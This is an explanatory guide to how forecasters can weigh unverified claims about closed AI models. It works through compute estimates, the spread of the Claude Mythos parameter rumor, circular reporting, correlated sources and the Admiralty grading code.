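# How to weigh unverified claims about closed AI systems when forecasting

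## What AI companies keep secret and why forecasters want it

An AI model is closed when its developer publishes neither its weights (the numbers it learned in training) nor its main technical details. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on closed models. Outsiders can use these models and look up their prices, but they can't look up how large a model is, how much text it was trained on or how much computing its training took. The developer of an open-weight model releases the weights, the architecture and enough code to run it. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) defines open-weight models in roughly this way.

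Forecasters need several of the facts that AI companies keep secret, so they rely partly on anonymous posts, rivals' remarks, leaked documents and outsiders' estimates. A statement from these sources is an unverified claim if neither the developer nor any public record has confirmed it. Forecasters have to decide how far to believe such a claim and whether to use its number in a forecast.

### Parameters, tokens and training compute

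A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed pattern of calculation, called an architecture. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes training as exposing the model to data and adjusting its parameters along the way. The data is split into tokens, pieces of text that are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. Developers measure their training sets in trillions of tokens.

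Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a large body of text, and developers track its progress through the loss, a measure of prediction error that falls as the model improves. In reinforcement learning, which follows, the model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. Anthropic's chief science officer explains that this second stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code and act as assistants, and that pretraining loss does not capture what they learn in it (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*).

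In the simplest designs, every parameter takes part in processing every token. A mixture of experts instead splits much of the network into parallel blocks, called "experts", and a small routing component sends each token through only a few of them. The model's total parameters are all the numbers it has learned, and its active parameters are the ones used to process any one token. The total determines how much memory the model fills, while the active count determines how much arithmetic each token requires. A rumor about a model's "size" is close to useless for some purposes if it doesn't specify which count the figure refers to.

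Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, in FLOP (floating-point operations). For pretraining, a simple rule gives a good approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations that training takes per active parameter for each token. Running the token forward through the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

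DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight mixture of experts from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is a convenient example because its developer published all the inputs: 671 billion total parameters, 37 billion active parameters, and 14.8 trillion training tokens. The rule gives 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13), or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Mistakenly using the total parameter count would give 6.0 × 10^25, which is 18 times too high. It would also wrongly put the model above 10^25 FLOP, the threshold above which the European Union's AI Act presumes systemic risk.

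Forecasters can also estimate the same quantity from hardware. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip running for a week at its rated speed performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. Multiplying that by the number of chips and the number of weeks gives the total. Real training runs reach only part of the rated speed, so this method needs an assumption about efficiency.

The rule of six also omits computing done outside pretraining. Pretraining made up 90 to 99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act, according to the research group Epoch AI, but developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, synthetic data and distillation (training one model on another's outputs), all of which can use a lot of computing. So even with the right inputs, the rule's estimate for a 2026 model is closer to a minimum than a total.

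### What developers publish and what they withhold

OpenAI's 2020 paper introducing GPT-3 gave the model's size, 175 billion parameters. The *GPT-4 Technical Report*, released in March 2023, omitted the model's size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications". It did confirm that GPT-4 was a Transformer, the standard design for language models, pretrained on public and licensed data and then trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. It also included pages of exam scores. One chart plotted loss against training compute for GPT-4 and smaller related models, but OpenAI had scaled the axis so that GPT-4's compute equaled 1, which let readers see the shape of the curve but not how much compute GPT-4 had used.

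Outsiders immediately tried to infer GPT-4's size from that chart. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) combined it with scaling laws from earlier research and estimated roughly 17 trillion parameters and 28 trillion training tokens. That much text had no obvious source, so the paper also suggested that about 1.1 trillion parameters and 2 trillion tokens looked more realistic if GPT-4 was a mixture of experts. The two parameter counts differ by a factor of about 15, and the choice between them depends on whether GPT-4 used that design, which OpenAI had not disclosed.

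Other developers also became more secretive, though not steadily. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic project, scores companies on 100 indicators of disclosure. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports an average score of 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024, when several companies disclosed their training compute for the first time, and 40 in 2025. The drop somewhat overstates the retreat, because the 2025 edition changed the indicators and made several of them stricter. But some of the drop came from companies withholding information they had previously shared. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed a training compute of 6.00 × 10^23 FLOP in 2024 but gave no figure in 2025. Six companies scored zero for basic information about the model, a category that includes size and architecture, on the project's website (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation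 Model Transparency Index*, 2025): Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI.

Open weights do not guarantee full documentation either. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) audited 41 releases by developers who publish weights and found that only two fully met the index's standard for reporting final training compute. Forecasters can usually estimate the compute themselves with the rule of six, because anyone can count a published model's parameters and 37 of the 41 releases met the standard for data size. They can't do the same for closed models, whose parameter counts and data sizes are both missing.

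By late 2026, a major launch came with a great deal of documentation but few of these numbers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives Fable 5.2's price ($8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens), its speed (up to 30% faster than the previous version) and many test results. Developers also publish long system cards, which report safety and capability tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the preceding version, for example, covers biological, cybersecurity and alignment risks. Developers describe training data only in general terms. Anthropic calls the training data of Claude Sonnet 5.5 a "proprietary mix" of public and private sources, and OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra's private third-party datasets without naming them in the summary that EU law requires.

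AI companies disclose hardware figures piecemeal. OpenAI said that it trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs in Texas, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*. Forecasters can't closely estimate total training compute from that number without knowing how long the run lasted, because the same chips would do four times as much computation in 120 days as in 30.

In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that the data would help competitors see where the company stood but judged that the need for shared safety measures outweighed this (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Within days, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham of the evaluation group METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026)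 that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. On December 4, Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve and an upper bound on the training compute of most Claude models released that year.

Outsiders still had to guess at parameter counts. A day after Anthropic's disclosure, the LessWrong commenter Vladimir Nesov cut an estimate of the active parameters in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 series from 650 billion to about 450 billion, in a reply to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*. Companies have a commercial reason to keep these counts secret. Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, points out that knowing a model's size would let outsiders check what it costs to run.

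### Forecasts that depend on the missing figures

Forecasters use training compute figures most directly to track the trend in training compute. Heim and Koessler put its growth at about four times a year since 2010. At that pace, a tenfold error in the estimate for a single model amounts to about 20 months of growth. A forecaster who plots a wrong figure for the newest and largest model can easily mistake the error for a change in the trend.

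Forecasters also use these quantities to estimate costs. Training cost depends on the number of operations the developer must buy and their price. The cost of answering users depends on active parameters, which affect how much arithmetic is needed, and total parameters, which affect how much memory is needed. Forecasters need at least a rough idea of both to judge whether a company sells its model at a loss.

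Forecasters have even less information about energy use. Ten of the 13 companies in the 2025 index disclosed none of the key information on environmental impact, according to Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centered AI. In its 2024 disclosure, since withdrawn, AI21 put the energy for those 6.00 × 10^23 FLOP at between 570,000 and 760,000 kilowatt-hours, or very roughly 10^18 operations per kilowatt-hour. Forecasters could use a ratio like that, updated for newer chips, to estimate a system's electricity use, but only if they had a figure for its compute.

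Regulators have used compute thresholds to decide which models their rules cover. Besides the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, a US executive order, since revoked, required companies to report models above 10^26. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU threshold by the end of 2028. Such forecasts rely on a count of models already above the threshold, and for closed models that count depends on outside estimates. These estimates need to be precise only near the threshold. A model estimated at 10^27 FLOP would still fall under the EU's rule if the estimate were 20 times too high.

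Timeline models, which forecast when AI will reach a given level of ability, often take compute as an input. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) studies METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete about half the time. It derives that growth in the time horizon is proportional to growth in compute, assuming that compute investment also drives better algorithms. Under that model, a lasting slowdown in compute growth delays every later milestone, so a mistaken belief about recent growth shifts the forecast dates. A forecaster who only extrapolates published test scores by release date, however, doesn't need hidden figures such as parameter counts.

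### Five kinds of claim

Unverified claims about closed models differ in what they assert, and also in how soon anyone finds out whether they were right.

1. A model exists or is coming. Such claims name a product, a codename or a release month. Most meet a clear test fairly quickly, because the company either launches the model or does not, although companies can also rename, delay or cancel one.

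2. A model has a certain size or architecture. SemiAnalysis, a newsletter on the chip industry, published a well-known account of GPT-4 as a sparse model, one that uses only some of its parameters at a time. Claims of this kind can stay open for years.

3. A model took a certain amount of data or compute. Many of these are really products of other claims. If a source overstates active parameters by a factor of two and tokens by a factor of two, the compute figure comes out four times too high.

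4. A model cost a certain amount to train or costs a certain amount to run. The word "cost" hides a choice, since it may cover only the final training run or also failed experiments, salaries and the purchase of chips. Two people can give figures ten times apart and both be right.

5. Work inside the company has reached a certain point. A typical claim is that an unreleased model far exceeds the public ones, or that AI now does much of the research. Companies have begun to publish some evidence on this themselves. OpenAI's loss data included an unreleased model, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of its research and development AI performs and how the company allocates its compute.

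An estimate of one kind of secret can depend on assumptions about another. For example, Nesov's revised estimate of the Opus 4 series' size relies on assumptions about Anthropic's profit margin, so a mistake about cost would lead to a mistake about size.

### Prior, likelihood ratio and base rate

Forecasters can use probability to decide how much a claim should move a forecast. The prior is what the forecaster believes before considering the claim. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the report would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives the new odds.

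Suppose prices and earlier models suggest a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that a coming model has more than two trillion total parameters. An anonymous account then posts that it does. The forecaster thinks such a post is only three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, because people with no inside knowledge also like to post large round numbers. Multiplying the odds by three gives 3 to 4, a probability of about 43%, so the claim is still more likely false than true. If the post were equally likely either way, the forecaster should keep the estimate at 20%.

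The base rate is the share of comparable past claims that proved right. If 8 of 20 similar posts proved right, it is 40%. It is calculated only from cases where somebody made a claim, so multiplying its odds by the ratio of 3 would count the post twice. It works better as a check on the 43%, and here the two roughly agree.

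## Tracing a claim to its origin and counting independent sources

In the last example, one anonymous post raised the forecaster's estimate from 20% to 43%. If ten accounts had posted the same figure, the forecaster would also need to find out whether ten people had learned it separately or nine had copied the first. That requires tracing the claim's provenance, the chain of people and pages through which it reached the reader. This mostly involves opening links and checking dates, and it often turns up a much weaker claim than the one the forecaster first saw.

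### Writing the claim as a testable sentence

The claim "Mythos is 10T" is too vague to be judged right or wrong. Before looking for its source, a forecaster should rewrite it so that a specification sheet from the developer would settle it. Claims like this usually leave out five details.

1. Which model? Companies give previews, final versions and cheaper variants similar names, and people on the internet make up names of their own.

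2. Total or active parameters? In DeepSeek-V3 the two counts differ by a factor of 18.

3. Pretraining or all training? A compute figure may or may not include reinforcement learning.

4. Which number format? Developers store parameters at different levels of precision. A model that fills 10 terabytes of memory has 10 trillion parameters if each takes 8 bits and 5 trillion if each takes 16, so anyone who worked out a count from memory had to assume a format. Chips also run faster in the less precise formats, which causes the same trouble for compute figures worked out from hardware.

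5. As of when? A claim about a model still in training may describe a plan that the company later changed.

The rumor about Mythos then becomes something like "Claude Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic gave to selected partners in April 2026, has between 9 and 11 trillion total parameters." (The third and fourth details don't matter for a plain parameter count.) Some of this wording is guesswork, because whoever first wrote "10 trillion" may have meant anything from 7 to 15 trillion and may not have known about the two ways of counting. It helps to note which words came from the source and which the forecaster added.

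### Finding the earliest appearance

A forecaster can trace a claim by opening the source it cites, checking that the claim is there, and repeating this for each earlier source. Writers often cite documents that don't contain the claim. If there is no citation, the forecaster can search for the figure in all its spellings ("10T", "ten trillion", "10-trillion-parameter"), sort the results by date, and check older versions of pages that have changed. The earliest appearance found may still not be the origin, which could be a deleted post or a private chat.

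Each link in the chain then gets one of five labels, according to how that person came by the claim.

- First-hand knowledge: the person saw the thing itself, such as an internal document or the training run.
- Hearsay: the person is passing on what somebody else said or wrote.
- Inference: the person worked it out from other facts. Nesov's estimate of the Opus 4 series' size is an inference.
- Forecast: the person expects it, or thinks that it would follow if a trend continued.
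- Invention: the person made it up.

Each claim needs its own label, because the same article can contain first-hand knowledge of one fact and hearsay about the next. Invention is hard to prove, so a forecaster will more often write "no basis found", and should give a link with that label about as little weight as an invented one.

Labels matter because people drop them when they repeat claims. Axios' *We're waiting for AI models like they're Taylor Swift albums* describes how leaks usually spread on the social network X. An account called "leo", with more than 34,000 followers, posts a leak. "Chubby", an aggregator with more than 130,000, picks it up, and then investors and AI writers add speculation. In one case Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, theorized that Anthropic had already trained a model called Mythos 2 and was using it to train Mythos 3. About a day later, AI news accounts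 were sharing this with siren emojis. Patel's theory was an inference, or perhaps a forecast, and the news accounts passed on hearsay about it. A reader who first saw the theory in their posts could easily have mistaken it for a leak.

### "Claude Mythos has 10 trillion parameters"

The Mythos rumor is a good exercise because it grew around a real leak. On March 26, 2026, Fortune reported that Anthropic had left nearly 3,000 unpublished files in a data store that anyone could search. Among them was a draft blog post announcing a model called Claude Mythos. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reports that two security researchers, Roy Paz of LayerX Security and Alexandre Pauwels of the University of Cambridge, had separately found and reviewed the material. Anthropic closed the store after Fortune contacted it, blamed "human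 error", and confirmed that it was testing a new model with early customers.

The passage Nolan quotes describes the size of Capybara, a new tier of model, only by comparison, as "larger and more intelligent than our Opus models". The next day, copies of what appeared to be the drafts were circulating online. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) reports two versions, identical except that one called the model Mythos and the other Capybara. The drafts also described cost in words, calling the model "very expensive for us to serve". Neither outlet reports a parameter count. This is decent evidence that the drafts didn't give one, because a reporter who had found "10 trillion parameters" in a leaked Anthropic document would hardly have left it out.

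Within days of the leak, a blogger sorted the verified reporting from the rest and found the figure in neither Fortune's coverage nor Anthropic's statements. The post, solomonneas.dev's *Claude Mythos*, also quotes the Substack writer Stephen Fitzpatrick, who had watched "ten trillion parameters, ten billion dollars to train" spread within hours of the Fortune story, mixed in with claims that did come from it. The earliest traceable sources are social media posts that name no document or witness.

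Someone could have arrived at the number without inside knowledge. Before the leak, Ege Erdil wrote in an essay for Epoch AI that the largest models would have reached close to 10 trillion parameters if they had kept growing as they did after GPT-3, but that they had instead become smaller. Nothing connects the essay to the rumor. But 10 trillion was already the obvious round number for the next big model, so people would probably have posted it about a new, larger Anthropic model whether or not it was true. The likelihood ratio of such a post is therefore close to 1.

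A YouTube channel called WorldofAI then covered the leak in a news roundup titled "Claude Mythos 5: Most Powerful Model Ever!", and several websites turned the video into text. Smith's *Leaked Details Reveal Anthropic's 'Claude Mythos 5' as 10-Trillion Parameter Model* credits the 10-trillion figure to Anthropic's unsecured files. The article is tagged "AI-Generated" and "Single Source", and its source is the video. ChatYT's *Claude Mythos 5* summarizes the same video and also attributes the number to the leak. ccm-design-engineer.netlify.app's *Claude Mythos Leak Signals 10T Param Frontier* is another summary of the video. A person searching for the model's size would find three articles that all rely on one video, and that video attributed to the leak a number that nobody who reported on the documents had found in them.

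Some writers were inconsistent in how cautiously they presented the figure. The headline of Paramkusham (2026), *Claude Mythos 5 Review*, gives 10 trillion as a fact, but the body calls it an estimate "based on corroborated reports and leaked internal documents" that Anthropic had not confirmed. The article, published on April 8, also says the leak happened "five weeks ago", when it was 13 days old. That error is a reason not to rely heavily on the word "corroborated". The article then uses the figure to predict a price of $50 to $100 or more per million input tokens. A later writer could cite that prediction as evidence that the model must be enormous, which would be circular because the prediction was based on the model's supposed size.

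reliabledataengineering.pages.dev went about it more sensibly, with one list for what Anthropic had confirmed and another for what came from the leaked draft, and a warning to treat the two differently. But the 10 trillion is in the second list, where it doesn't belong. A careful grade does no good if it is attached to the wrong source. In *The AI They Built and Refused to Ship* (2026) the hedge disappears within a single page: the header has "~10T Est. Parameters", while the text below has a flat "10 trillion parameters".

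At the end of the chain, the rumor was presented as an official announcement. pixelmind-ai-delta.vercel.app's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* calls the model the first "publicly acknowledged" one of its size, and ai-prompt-packs-site.vercel.app's *Claude Mythos 5* says Anthropic has "officially launched" it. Anthropic had acknowledged a model but no number, so the official confirmation of its size was invented, whether by a person or a language model. These writers may not have copied one another in this order, but the claim still changed in one direction, from a figure people were passing around to one the company had supposedly announced.

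At least one aggregator checked its source. *Anthropic Claude Mythos AI World's Newest Obsession a 10-Trillion Parameter* traced its story to the website Geeky Gadgets, looked for a supporting announcement or technical paper from Anthropic, and found none. It then called 10 trillion parameters an unprecedented leap from GPT-4's roughly 1.7 trillion, a figure OpenAI has never confirmed.

The leak's other claim, that the model existed, had a much shorter history. Fortune had the documents, and Anthropic confirmed the model the same day. Twelve days later, on April 7, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Its details fit the drafts, which had announced that training was finished. According to the card, Anthropic first used an early version internally on February 24. The drafts had described gradually widening access, but Anthropic decided against general release and gave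 the model to a limited set of partners for defensive security work. The card describes the data sources and the later stages of training but gives no parameter count.

The two claims appeared in the same articles, and the true one probably made the other easier to believe. Anthropic's confirmation is good evidence that the drafts were genuine, but it doesn't support the parameter count, which wasn't in them. Mythos Preview may well have about 10 trillion parameters, but without a source for that number, the forecaster should stay close to their prior estimate, based on prices, hardware and earlier models.

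The drafts used the name "Claude Mythos", without the 5, but Anthropic later released models called Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. *Behold Mythos!*, an article about that release from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the parameter count as undisclosed. Yet anyone who now looks up the size of Claude Mythos 5 will find articles that confidently state one, written before Anthropic had released anything under that name.

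### A number that confirmed itself

The Mythos figure spread mostly through websites that few forecasters would trust, but an earlier rumor spread through a research paper. *CodeFusion* (Singh, Cambronero and colleagues, 2023), released in October of that year, presented a small code-writing model from Microsoft and compared it with larger ones. It listed GPT-3.5-turbo, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, at 20 billion parameters, a figure OpenAI had not published. Microsoft was OpenAI's main investor and ran its models, so readers had some reason to think that the researchers had accidentally revealed something they knew.

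On the *CodeFusion* page at Hugging Face, a site where people share models and discuss papers, readers wondered whether the 20 billion was a typo. The Decoder's *GPT-3.5 might be a strong example of the efficiency potential* treated the figure as a leak, though it put the word in quotation marks, and said OpenAI had presumably compressed the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Weak numbers often gain credibility this way, because an explanation of why a figure makes sense feels like evidence for it.

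Singh withdrew the paper four days after posting it. The withdrawal notice calls the figure "inappropriately sourced conjecture", states that the researchers had no direct knowledge of it, and links to the only article they had relied on. SomeOddCodeGuy reports in *Clearing up confusion* that a blogger followed the link to a Forbes article from February 2023, which described "ChatGPT" as having 20 billion parameters. That article came out before OpenAI released GPT-3.5-turbo, so the paper had applied the figure to a different model.

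Forbes may not have been the origin either. gHacks' *What is the difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3?*, an undated article from ChatGPT's early days, gives the same figure of 20 billion. In the comments, a reader asks where the number came from and says they found nothing to support it.

This is circular reporting, in which a respectable intermediary repeats a claim and the repetition is mistaken for confirmation. An online primer called *ChatGPT* still includes the claim that the Microsoft paper "confirmed previous rumors" of 20 billion parameters. The paper's figure came from the press, so it confirmed nothing. The withdrawal removes one supposed source but doesn't show that the figure was wrong, so the forecaster should go back to the probability they held before the paper appeared.

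### How much several reports are worth

Copies and independent discoveries are the two extremes. Many reports fall in between, for example when two analysts read the same price list but do their own calculations. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a group of dependent sources gives only as much information as some smaller number of independent ones. If the sources are equally accurate and every pair is equally correlated, the smaller number has a simple formula, which Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, restate:

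effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of reports and ρ (rho) is the correlation between their errors, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. The formula comes from the variance of an average. If each estimate has error variance σ² and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the average of the n estimates has error variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. The average of m independent estimates has error variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

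Five reports with a pairwise correlation of ρ = 0.8 count as 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.8), or about 1.2 independent reports. More reports add little, because the effective number can't exceed 1/ρ, which is 1.25 here.

| Number of reports | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 1 |
| 20 | 20 | 4.2 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 1 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 5 | 2 | 1.25 | 1 |

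Suppose five analysts each estimate a model's size, with a 90% interval from a third of their estimate to three times it. If their errors were independent, averaging the five estimates on a logarithmic scale would narrow the interval to a factor of about 1.6 either way. With a correlation of 0.8 between their errors, it would narrow only to a factor of about 2.7, so the other four estimates would add very little to the first.

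Broomell and Budescu cite studies that found correlations between experts of 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modeling and 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine. In another study, 13 managers and salespeople at *Time* magazine forecast its annual page sales from the same five pieces of information, and their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. By the formula, those 13 people are equivalent to about 1.6 independent forecasters. The comparison is loose because the formula needs the correlation between people's errors, and some of this agreement presumably came from experts being right. Even so, 0.8 is a fair guess for the correlation between people who all read the same few accounts on X.

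Broomell and Budescu also describe the psychologist Robin Hogarth's result that adding an expert helps more if that expert lowers the group's average correlation, so the most accurate person available isn't always the best choice. A forecaster deciding where to look next for evidence about a closed model can learn more from a rough estimate of its size, based on its speed or knowledge, than from a sixth well-connected account, provided that whoever made the estimate didn't adjust the assumptions until they matched the rumor.

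The formula deals with scattered errors but doesn't correct for a bias that all the sources share, and the forecaster has to guess ρ. Real claims also come in clusters, with many copies of one report and perhaps one or two others, so it's better to merge the copies before applying the formula. For Mythos, the three write-ups of the WorldofAI video count as one report.

For claims that are either true or false, odds are easier to use. Suppose the prior odds are 1 to 3 (a probability of 25%) and each report has a likelihood ratio of 3. Two independent reports give 1/3 × 3 × 3 = 3, so the odds are 3 to 1 and the probability is 75%. If the second report is a copy of the first, it would have appeared whether or not the claim was true, so its likelihood ratio is 1. The odds are then 1/3 × 3 × 1 = 1, or a probability of 50%.

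Often the forecaster can't tell whether the second account is independent or copying the first. Suppose it copies whatever it sees half the time. The other half, it relies only on its own contact and posts 30% of the time if the claim is true and 10% if it is false. Once the first report is out, the account will post with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 65% if the claim is true and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 55% if it is false. The ratio is about 1.2, which moves the forecaster from 50% to 54%. A post known to be independent would move the forecaster to 75%. An even chance of independence gives much less than half that gain because copying produces far more posts than real contacts do, so any given post is probably a copy.

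The effective number also provides a shortcut. Five independent reports, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, would multiply the odds by 3^5, or 243, and take the forecaster from 25% to nearly 99%. With ρ = 0.8, the effective number is about 1.2, so the multiplier is about 3^1.2, or 3.7, which takes the forecaster to about 55%. This is only an approximation, because Clemen and Winkler studied numerical estimates.

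### Signs of a shared origin

Nobody publishes the correlation between two rumors, so a forecaster has to look for traces of copying.

Shared mistakes are the best evidence of a common source, because two independent sources can both get a fact right but are unlikely to make the same mistake by chance. For example, the "5" in "Claude Mythos 5" wasn't in the drafts, yet it appears in the WorldofAI video, in Paramkusham's review and in the articles about an official announcement. ChatYT's summary attributes the leak to "Enthropic", which looks like a speech-recognition error from the video's soundtrack. If another site used the same spelling, it almost certainly took its text from the video or the summary.

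Shared odd rounding is also evidence of copying. The Decoder repeats a rumor that GPT-4 combined 16 parts of about 111 billion parameters each, which makes 1.776 trillion and rounds to 1.8 trillion. Yet Paramkusham, SomeOddCodeGuy and the aggregator that checked the Mythos story all give about 1.7 trillion. Probably someone cut off the digits instead of rounding, and others copied the result. A shared round number such as 10 trillion is weaker evidence of copying.

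When a claim appears on 20 sites within two days of a news story, one post usually prompted the rest. Unrelated details that always appear together, such as the 10 trillion parameters and the 10 billion dollars in the posts that Fitzpatrick saw, also suggest a common source. So does a shared citation, or a list of topics in the same order as in a particular video.

Matching phrases used to be the easiest sign that two texts shared a source. Now that language models can rewrite an article in seconds, different wording is only weak evidence of different sources. Rewriting usually leaves names, figures and mistakes unchanged.

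### When two anonymous reports count as two

With anonymous sources, the forecaster can't ask who told whom. By default, the forecaster should count two anonymous reports as one, and count them as two only if there is a positive reason to think they came by different routes.

A good reason to count two reports as independent is that the second person could not have seen the first report. A post by the second person, archived before the first report became public, would show this. It also helps if the two people would have learned the fact in different ways, such as one by working on the model and the other by supplying the chips. Small disagreements are weak evidence of independence. If one source gives 1.9 trillion total parameters and another gives "a bit over two", they may well have learned it separately, whereas two sources who both give exactly 1.9 may have read the same post. If a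 reporter with a good record knows both identities and writes that each had direct knowledge, that is stronger evidence than any of these.

Claims from named sources also need to be traced to their origin. For example, Elon Musk's public figures for the size of Claude models would add evidence beyond the rumors only if he got them from a separate source.

Two honest insiders may be independent sources for one claim but not for another. If two employees separately tell a reporter about a memo that gives a model's size, they are two sources for the memo's existence, but the memo is still the only source for the size. If its author confused total with active parameters, both employees will repeat the mistake. Paz and Pauwels were in this position with the Anthropic files. Because each of them had located the material, Fortune had good evidence that it was there. But everything they could report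 about the model's abilities came from the same drafts, which Anthropic had written to announce its own product.

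## Grading the source and the claim separately

Fortune had good sources for the Anthropic leak, but good sources sometimes pass on documents with mistakes in them, and even a website that usually prints nonsense can publish a true figure. A forecaster who gives each report a single grade can't show whether it reflects the source or the claim. During the Second World War, the British Admiralty's Naval Intelligence Division developed a code that grades the two separately, and NATO forces still use it.

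### The Admiralty Code

The letter grades the source, who can be completely reliable (A), usually reliable (B), fairly reliable (C), not usually reliable (D) or unreliable (E). The number grades the credibility of the report, which can be confirmed by other sources (1), probably true (2), possibly true (3), doubtful (4) or improbable (5). F and 6 mean the grader can't judge. So a probably true report from a fairly reliable source is a C2.

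The letter depends on the source's past. *Confidence Assertions in Cyber-Security for an Information-Sharing Environment* (2021) defines an A source as one with a history of complete reliability, and a C source as one that leaves some doubt but has given valid information before. A source with no history must get an F, which does not mean the grader distrusts it. According to *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence* (2024), a source also gets an F if nothing it delivered earlier was relevant. Most accounts that post about the size of closed models would start with an F and keep it for a long time, because claims about size can remain unresolved for years.

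The grader is supposed to choose the number by comparing the claim with everything else known about the subject, regardless of who made it. Under NATO's older definitions, a 5 contradicts earlier information, and a 6 has nothing to compare it with. A 1 requires confirmation from a different source, which makes it the easiest grade to give by mistake. Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, asked what a 1 is worth if a few sources confirm one another's report of something highly improbable. This happens often with AI rumors, so graders should check that the sources are independent before giving a 1. The three write-ups of the WorldofAI video don't justify a 1 for the Mythos figure, because they all rely on the same video.

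Separate grades also help a forecaster decide what to do next. If a usually reliable reporter publishes a claim that looks improbable (a B5), either the reporter has made a rare mistake or the forecaster misunderstands the model, and it's worth spending an afternoon to find out which. If a bad source makes a plausible claim (an E2), the forecaster should look for a better source. Averaging each report's two grades would give both reports the same middling score.

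### How officers used the grades

In practice, officers seldom graded the source and the claim separately. Samet, who worked at the US Army's research institute for the behavioral sciences, summarizes a field exercise that Baker, McKendry and Mace studied in 1968. Fewer than half of the reports in the exercise had grades. Of the grades officers did give, 87% were matching pairs (A1, B2, C3 and so on to F6), and B2 alone accounted for 74%.

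Baker and Mace followed this up with officers on an intelligence course. The officers' grades differed from the school's answers about 15% of the time for the source and 49% of the time for the report. Giving officers a flow diagram of simple questions made no difference, which suggests that a checklist may not fix the problem.

Matching grades are sometimes justified. If the grader knows only who sent a report, the source's record is the best available guide to whether the report is true, as Samet points out. But if the grader gave a 2 only because the source was a B, a reader who treats the two grades as separate reasons to believe the report counts the source's record twice. And when three-quarters of all grades are B2, graders are mostly assigning that grade out of habit.

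Samet's own experiment studied the people who read the grades, using 37 Army captains near the end of a course for intelligence officers. They could consult the Army manual's section on the code throughout the main tasks. Forty-nine captains attended both sessions, two weeks apart, but Samet dropped 12 for incoherent answers, so the results probably understate the confusion.

In one task, the captains saw 100 pairs of reports. One report in each pair predicted an attack on camp X and the other an attack on camp Y, and the captains judged which attack was more likely. One report always had the better source grade and the other the better credibility grade, for example A3 against C1. The captains chose the report with the better credibility grade 72% of the time in the first session and 78% in the second.

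In another task, the captains saw only one of a report's two grades and estimated how likely each possible value of the other was. Ten treated the two scales as unrelated, as the manual describes them. The other 27 expected the grades to match. When told that a source was graded C, for example, they thought the claim's most likely grade was 3.

Samet also asked for the probability that a report was true, given only its letter or only its number. The captains' average answers were:

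| Source grade | Average | Report grade | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, completely reliable | 86% | 1, confirmed by other sources | 93% |
| B, usually reliable | 73% | 2, probably true | 79% |
| C, fairly reliable | 57% | 3, possibly true | 61% |
| D, not usually reliable | 36% | 4, doubtful | 38% |
| E, unreliable | 18% | 5, improbable | 21% |

The captains' individual answers varied widely around these averages. Their figures for "fairly reliable" ranged from 40% to 80%, as did their figures for "possibly true". The lowest figure for "probably true" was 53%, which was also the highest for "improbable".

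When the captains saw both grades, each step down in credibility lowered a report's score by about 15 points, and each step down in reliability lowered it by about 7. An A3 and a C2 both scored 74%. A report graded improbable but from a completely reliable source scored 38%, while a confirmed report from an unreliable source scored about 75%.

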